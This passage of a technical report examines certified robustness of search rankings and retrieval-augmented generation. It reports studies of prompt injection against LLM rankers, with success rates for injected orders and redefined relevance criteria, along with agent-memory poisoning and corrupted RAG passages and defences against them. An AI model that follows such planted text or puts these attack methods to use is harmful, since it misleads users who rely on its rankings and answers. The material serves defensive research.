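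Under Wu and colleagues' definition, every permitted version of a document ideally has the same meaning for a human reader. If the meaning hasn't changed, the document's relevance shouldn't have changed either, so it has no reason to rise in the ranking. An author who adds missing information or rewrites a confusing explanation will usually exceed the limit on permitted changes, and the certificate doesn't prevent the resulting document from entering the top K.

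This reply is reasonable for most synonym swaps, but it assumes that the page was ranked correctly before the edit. If the ranker scored the hospital's page too low because it didn't connect "analgesics" with "painkillers", the edit corrects the score without changing the page's relevance.

CertDR can avoid that mistake. If the two words have the same perturbation set, the smoothed ranker gives the page the same score with either word, so the hospital isn't at a disadvantage for using the technical one. But the score also doesn't rise when an editor switches to the plain word, which makes the page more useful to patients even though a doctor would say the meaning is unchanged.

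The reply fails when the limit allows any word to change, as in *RobustMask*, because correcting one word, such as changing a dose from 50 milligrams to 5, can make a dangerous page useful.

Even if every permitted edit preserved relevance, that would only justify keeping the newcomer where it was. It wouldn't show that the pages in the top K belong there. The certificate protects an irrelevant page at place 4 as much as a relevant one, and it equally protects a page that reached the top K through manipulation before the search engine issued it.

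The protection may not last, though. The limit applies to changes from the text that the search engine certified, so an author can sometimes get further in several steps. In the earlier five-document example, with K = 2, one permitted edit can raise C from 0.70 to 0.85, still below B's 0.88. The search engine then ranks the list again using the new text. If a second edit can add another 0.04, C reaches 0.89 and takes second place. Neither step violates a certificate, because the second list has a margin of only 0.03 and would fail the test.

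This works only if the second round allows changes that the first didn't, which may happen if the limit is a share of the words or if a synonym has synonyms that the original word lacked. Both honest authors and manipulators can use this slow route. A search engine could close it by measuring all later edits against the first version it stored, but this would also hold back honest authors for longer.

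The guarantee is still useful despite this objection, most of all when somebody has good evidence that the list is right. Liu and colleagues name medical and financial search among the areas where robustness matters most. A search engine could have experts check the top results for its most common medical queries and then certify those lists. For most other queries, nobody has checked the results, so a certificate may protect bad results as well as good ones.

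### Choosing K

K should depend on how many results people use. In 2005, Joachims and colleagues found that students looked much less at results after the first five or six, which were the ones they could see without scrolling. Attention fell sharply again after the tenth result, where the page ended. For readers using desktop computers at the time, 5, 6 or 10 was therefore a natural choice for K.

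K should probably be smaller for phones, perhaps 3. The European Commission reports that position affects clicks more on small screens. *Device-dependent click-through rate estimation in Google organic search results* found that click rates on smartphones start high and fall quickly over the first few positions, whereas on desktops they decline steadily. An AI summary at the top of the page leaves even less room for ordinary results on the first screen.

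A smaller K was also easier to certify in Wu and colleagues' tests. The table shows the share of lists for which BERT got a certificate, in percent:

| K | Possible use | Passages | Web documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Phone screen | 14.5 | 11.5 |
| 10 | Results page | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| 30 | Shortlist | 1.5 | 0 |

A search engine that serves both phones and desktops might want certificates at K = 3 and K = 10 for the same list. At most 9.5% of the passage lists and 3.0% of the web document lists could have had both certificates.

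The guarantee suits a shortlist because users care more about which items are on it than about their order. A researcher who reads all 30 articles on a list loses little if the best one moves from first place to twentieth, but loses something if a manipulated article replaces a useful one. The guarantee also suits K = 1, since a single result has no order to protect. It is least suited to an ordinary page of ten results, where readers can see the whole set but mostly click near the top.

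Unfortunately, certificates are also rarest for shortlists. A weaker guarantee may sometimes be enough, because a researcher with a shortlist of 30 articles can tolerate one or two new entries, and some alternative certificates allow for that.

### Needs and promises

The table assumes a pointwise ranker and edits within the stated limit.

| Need | Does a top-K certificate meet it? | What would help |
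|---|---|---|
| No undeserving newcomer in the top K | Yes, but it keeps deserving ones out too | Checking the list before certifying it |
| The best result stays first | Only if it is already first and no other top-K page rises | A certificate at K = 1 |
| Useful results keep their places | They stay in the top K, but can fall within the tail | A larger K, if the margin allows it |
| Harmful pages don't appear | No | Removing them before ranking |
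| Equally good pages share attention | No | Alternating pages of similar quality |
| An improved page can rise into the top K | Only if the improvement goes beyond the limit | A separate review of corrected pages |

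## Does the guarantee hold when a language model ranks or reads the results?

This report has so far assumed that a pointwise ranker orders the results and a person reads them, but language models now do both. Some rank documents by comparing them with each other, so the single inequality behind a top-K certificate no longer applies. Others read all K results and write an answer, which is reliable only if most of those results are trustworthy.

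### Ranking by comparison

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, describe four ways to rank with a language model:

- In pointwise ranking, the model scores each document separately. This often requires the model's internal probabilities, which commercial services may not reveal.
- In pairwise ranking, the model reads two documents and picks the more relevant one. This is slow for long lists, since 100 candidates form 4,950 pairs.
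- In setwise ranking, the model picks the best document from a small set, such as four. A sorting algorithm builds the list from many such choices.
- In listwise ranking, the model reads all the documents and writes out their order.

The one-inequality test can fail with a listwise ranker. Suppose that such a ranker scores three documents, K is 1, and C's author can choose between two permitted edits:

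| | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| First edit to C | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 | B |
| Second edit to C | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | C |

C never scores more than 0.58, far below A's original 0.90, so the list passes the one-inequality test. But both edits also lower A's score, for example because C's text now casts doubt on A's. The test doesn't account for this drop because it compares C's new score with A's original one.

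The second edit violates the top-K guarantee, since C takes first place. The first edit doesn't, because Wu and colleagues' definition only requires the edited document to stay out of the top K. Yet the user now gets B instead of A, although nobody edited either of them. For a listwise ranker, both the test and the definition have to cover the whole list. If $L'$ is the list after an edit and $f(q,x\mid L')$ is the score of document $x$ when the ranker reads $L'$, the top K set is safe if

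$$\max_{x\in\text{tail}} f(q,x\mid L')<\min_{y\in\text{top }K} f(q,y\mid L')$$

for every permitted edit. Both sides now depend on the edit.

Pairwise ranking has a milder version of the problem. C's text can't affect the comparison between A and B, but it can affect their ranks. Suppose that A beats B and C, B beats C, and the system ranks documents by number of wins. If an edit to C reverses only its comparison with A, each document has one win, so B now ties with A even though neither of their texts changed.

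Randomized smoothing could in principle still provide a certificate for a listwise ranker that gives scores. If the system masks 90% of the words in every 58-word passage, any particular edited word appears in about 10% of the copies of the list. One edited word can therefore raise or lower any document's average score by up to 0.10, so the boundary margin has to exceed 0.20, twice as much as for a pointwise ranker. If five authors change one word each, at least one edited word appears in 42% of the copies, and the margin has to exceed 0.84. With a pointwise ranker, five authors can do no more damage than the most successful one could alone.

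### How far added text can move a ranking

Yin and colleagues measured how easily text inside a document can change a model's choice. They first had each model compare untouched documents, either two at a time or in groups of four. They then added text to a document that the model hadn't put first and repeated the comparison. One version of the text told the model to choose that document, and another redefined what counted as relevant. They counted the attack as a success if the model now put that document first.

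The table shows success rates in percent on the TREC DL 2019 queries, with the text placed at the end of the document. It leaves out direct orders in listwise ranking, which required a different text.

| Model | Order, pairwise | Order, setwise | New criteria, pairwise | New criteria, setwise | New criteria, listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 73 | 3 | 71 | 18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96 | 90 | 95 | 96 | 97 |
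| Gemma-3-27B | 99 | 95 | 71 | 91 | 99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | No valid output |

Larger models were generally easier to manipulate, perhaps because they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Exceptions included the smallest Qwen3 model, which followed direct orders in almost every pairwise test. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

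A second experiment tested a complete search system. BM25 supplied 100 candidates per query, the language model re-ranked them setwise, and every irrelevant candidate contained the attacker's text. In the worst condition, nDCG@10 for Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.73 to 0.07. BM25 alone scored 0.51, so under this attack the system would have ranked results much better without the language model. The test doesn't show what a single author could achieve, since dozens of documents contained the text at once.

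Flan-T5-XL's score barely changed, from 0.69 before the attack to between 0.69 and 0.71 after it. Its score before the attack was also close to that of the best model in the test, which scored 0.75 without an attack. Flan-T5 is an older kind of model, in which one part reads the whole text in both directions before another writes the answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that this design makes it less likely to follow instructions near the end of its input. They didn't design the attack text specifically to fool Flan-T5, so a targeted attack might work better. The smallest Gemma model also kept its score, but only because that score was already low, at 0.23.

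Text can manipulate a language model's ranking without containing anything that looks like a command. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, added short, natural-sounding text to product descriptions and had four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rank the products listwise. The promoted product's average place was between 2.4 and 5.3, depending on the model and the type of product. Without the text it should have been about 5.5, the average place in a shuffled list of ten. Both extremes came from DeepSeek-7B, with 2.4 for coffee machines and 5.3 for books. These averages don't show how often a product entered the top three. A filter that looks only for suspicious commands would probably miss much of this text.

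A search engine can restore the one-inequality test by using its language model as a pointwise ranker, which scores each document separately. Text added to one document then can't lower a competitor's score, but it can still raise that document's own score. Adding a whole sentence would exceed the limits of most existing certificates.

### Documents with no earlier version

A limit on edits also does not apply to a page that someone publishes after the search engine has certified the list. The page has no original version to compare it with, so its author can write anything.

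With a pointwise ranker, the number of new pages still limits the damage. Each new page, like an edited one, can push the others down by at most one place, so if $t$ new pages enter the candidate list, at least $K-t$ of the original top K remain. For example, three new pages can replace at most three of the top ten, whatever text they contain and however small the margins are. A listwise ranker doesn't guarantee even this, because one new page can change how the model ranks all the others.

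The limit on the number of malicious documents has to come from outside the ranker. A small limit is hard to justify for the open web, where anybody can publish a hundred pages. A closed system has more control over who can add documents.

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) uses this kind of limit to protect the memory of AI agents that save notes from past conversations and retrieve them later. A hostile user can plant a false note that misleads the agent when it helps somebody else. Sharma argues that no filter can give a worst-case guarantee against such notes by checking only their content, because an attacker can always write a fluent, relevant note that makes a false claim.

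The system signs every note that arrives through the normal route and ignores unsigned ones. This blocks notes written directly to the database, but not notes from ordinary users, which get valid signatures. To guard against malicious notes from these users, the agent retrieves 20 notes, draws five at random and writes an answer, and does this five times. A second language model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label determines which answer the user sees.

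If one of the 20 notes is hostile, each draw has a 25% chance of including it. The chance that at least three of the five draws include it is 10.4%, which is the certified limit on the attack's success rate. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. The limit rises to 40.2% with two hostile notes and 68.4% with three, so the certificate is useful only if the attacker can plant very few notes. The certificate also assumes that a malicious answer needs three votes to win. With three possible verdicts, the votes can split two, two and one, so the system has to settle ties against the malicious answer. A wrong verdict from the judge could break the guarantee too.

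Defences without a certificate can handle both new and edited documents without limiting their number. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) looks for passages whose match with the query depends on a few fragile features, as it may when an attacker has optimized the text. It randomly drops words from the passage or switches off parts of the model, then measures how much the score's sensitivity to some of the model's parameters varies between runs. It lowers the scores of passages whose sensitivity varies a lot.

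The researchers tested the defence on three question sets, with a language model answering from the top five passages. Without the defence, attacks produced the attacker's answer to between 76% and 91% of questions on average, according to a model that judged the answers. With it, they never did. When the attackers adapted their texts to the defence, they succeeded between 1.6% and 3.4% of the time.

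These numbers are better than any certificate in this field can provide, but they apply only to the attacks tested. Yin, Qi and Cheng don't claim that every hostile passage is unstable, and a plainly written false page might not be. On one set of questions, HotpotQA, the defence also lowered answer quality in the absence of an attack from 0.44 to 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### When a language model reads the top K

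In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system passes the top K passages to a language model, which uses them to answer the user's question. People click mostly on the first few results, but the model receives all K passages as one text, and the last passage can affect the answer as much as the first.

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) put an attacker's instructions into one of ten passages. Mistral-7B's accuracy on 100 questions about the news fell from 64% to 49% when the instructions were in the first passage, and to 12% when they were in the tenth. GPT-4o-mini was more vulnerable to the first passage, where the instructions reduced its accuracy from 77% to 49%, compared with 64% for the tenth. A guarantee on the top K set therefore suits these models better than it suits human readers, because a hostile passage can do serious harm anywhere in the set.

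The harm grows with the number of corrupted passages. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, three passages per question and told it to answer only from them. Fasolino used simple rules to change names or numbers in the passages, or to insert a "not". The model counted as fooled if it answered a question correctly with clean passages but failed with corrupted ones.

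| Corrupted passages | Fooled | 95% interval | Model declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0–1.3% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 25.0–47.6% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 40.1–66.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 51.5–92.0% | 62.9% |

"Fooled" here includes cases where the model declined to answer. When all three passages were corrupted, only 15.2% of answers repeated a false detail that the rules had introduced. Corrupting passages this way is therefore more useful for stopping the system from working than for spreading a particular lie.

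The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 37 different questions. The rules also couldn't change every passage, because many contained no number or suitable name. The questions with three corrupted passages may therefore differ from those with one, which could explain part of the increase.

The instruction to use only the passages made the model especially dependent on them. It answered 77.6% of questions correctly with clean passages, but 83.7% with no passages and permission to use its own knowledge. When it received three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 cases. Models freer to use their own knowledge might resist false passages better on familiar topics, though not on facts they have never seen.

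Fasolino corrupted the passages after the search system selected them, so a top-K certificate wouldn't have prevented this attack. But the results show why small sets need a strict guarantee. If K is 3, even one hostile passage may spoil a third of the answers.

### Finding the honest majority

ReliabilityRAG tries to remove hostile passages before the model writes its final answer. It works in four steps:

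1. The language model answers the question once for each passage, using only that passage.
2. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The system finds the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If several groups are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked passages.
4. The language model answers the question again, using only that group.

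Suppose that two of five passages are hostile, and the largest consistent groups are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. The system keeps {1, 2, 3}. Finding the groups is quick for up to 20 passages, which have about a million possible combinations.

If the contradiction check makes no mistakes, the method removes every hostile passage as long as fewer than half are hostile. The honest passages agree with each other, so they form a group of more than K/2. A group with a hostile passage can't include an honest one, because their answers contradict each other, so it has fewer than K/2 members. With ten passages, the method can withstand four hostile ones but not five.

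This assumes that all honest passages agree, which is reasonable for "What is the capital of Norway?" but not for "What is the best family car?". It also assumes that a hostile passage leads to a different answer from the honest ones, but if it doesn't, the attacker has usually achieved little.

Shen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an imperfect check. It requires that at most a fifth of the passages be hostile and that the check's errors be rare and independent. The chance of selecting a hostile passage then falls exponentially as the number of passages grows. However, the theorem gives no specific probability for ten passages, and its conditions get stricter as the list gets longer. With 20 passages, four of them hostile, the guarantee holds only if the check wrongly finds a contradiction between two honest answers in at most about 3% of cases. With 200 passages, the limit is about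 0.3%.

Those standards are demanding. The contradiction model is about 91% accurate on a standard benchmark and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Its errors also may not be independent, since a hostile answer worded to get past one comparison could get past others. Simulations provide encouraging evidence, but not a proof. They assumed independent errors, with a check that reported false contradictions 5% of the time and missed 20% of real ones. The risk stayed near zero for up to about three hostile passages out of ten, or seven out of twenty.

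The method also worked well in the tests with the news questions. The table shows accuracy in percent when one of the ten passages contained the attacker's instructions:

| Model | Defence | No attack | Attack in place 1 | Attack in place 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 64 | 49 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 68 | 60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 64 | 48 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 66 | 68 |
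| GPT-4o-mini | None | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |

For longer lists, Shen and colleagues draw 20 small samples of passages, with higher-ranked passages more likely to appear, and look for a consistent majority among the answers generated from them. In their experiments with 50 passages, each passage had 90% of the weight of the one ranked above it, so the first had about 10% of the total weight and the 50th had 0.06%. This weighting makes low-ranked hostile passages nearly harmless, but it gives attackers a strong reason to get their passages ranked higher.

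### Limiting how far the input can move

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for a majority in another way. It takes eight passages, forms all 56 possible groups of three, and turns each group into a vector. It then looks for the group at the centre of the smallest region that contains more than half of the groups, averages the vectors of that group's three passages, and gives the result to the language model.

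The guarantee requires more than half of the groups to be free of hostile passages. With one hostile passage among the eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean. With two, only 20 are, so the guarantee covers a single hostile passage. If the system retrieves 20 passages, the guarantee can cover three hostile ones. Tan and colleagues also tested the method with four hostile passages in 20, and it still performed well in practice. However, the guarantee doesn't apply to those results because at most 49% of the groups were clean.

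The certificate limits the angle by which hostile passages can move the vector of the selected group, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same. The limits are also loose. In the main tests under attack, they ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. Vectors 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero, so many of these certificates would allow the system to select a group with a completely different meaning.

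The paper is also inconsistent about its assumptions. The main text says the guarantee holds even when clean and hostile passages have very similar vectors, but an appendix assumes that groups with hostile passages are clearly separate from most clean groups. The appendix explains that without this gap, no distance-based method can be sure of selecting a clean group. Both statements can be partly right, because the limit on the angle requires only a clean majority, while the claim that the selected group is clean also requires the gap.

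The practical results are much better than the certificates guarantee. When one passage in eight was hostile, attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded for 46% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset without a defence and 1% with *PRA-RAG*. *PRA-RAG* also raised accuracy under attack from 26% to 62%. The experiments covered passages with false information and passages meant to make the model refuse to answer, but Tan and colleagues did not design the method for passages that give the model new instructions.

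### Joining the two guarantees

ReliabilityRAG and *PRA-RAG* both assume that few of the K passages are hostile, but neither proves it. A top-K certificate could help support this assumption. Suppose a search engine has checked its first ten results for a medical query and found them all honest. If the list has a certificate at K = 10, no permitted edit can bring a hostile page from lower in the list into the ten results that the language model reads.

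A weaker certificate might be enough. If at least eight of the original ten passages are certain to stay, at most two of the ten can be malicious replacements, which meets the one-fifth limit in ReliabilityRAG's theorem for an imperfect check. *PRA-RAG* with eight passages would need at least seven of the original eight to stay.

The certificate still covers the set of ten passages if a pointwise ranker selects them and a language model then only rearranges them. It does not apply if the language model chooses the ten from 100.

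Even with the right order, the combined guarantee can fail in several ways. Site owners can rewrite the ten honest pages after the check. A certificate for tail documents doesn't limit such edits, and changing the content of three pages is enough to exceed the one-fifth limit, even if they keep their places. New pages can also enter the top ten. Two of them reach the limit, and a third exceeds it.

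Counting hostile passages among all ten can also be misleading. In their experiments, Shen and colleagues discard passages from which the model can't answer the question. Suppose two of the ten passages are hostile and six of the honest ones are discarded. That leaves two honest passages and two hostile ones, and the group with the higher-ranked passages decides the answer.

A top-K certificate doesn't protect that ranking. If attackers move their two hostile pages from places 9 and 10 to places 1 and 2, the top ten still contains the same pages, but the hostile group now wins the tie.
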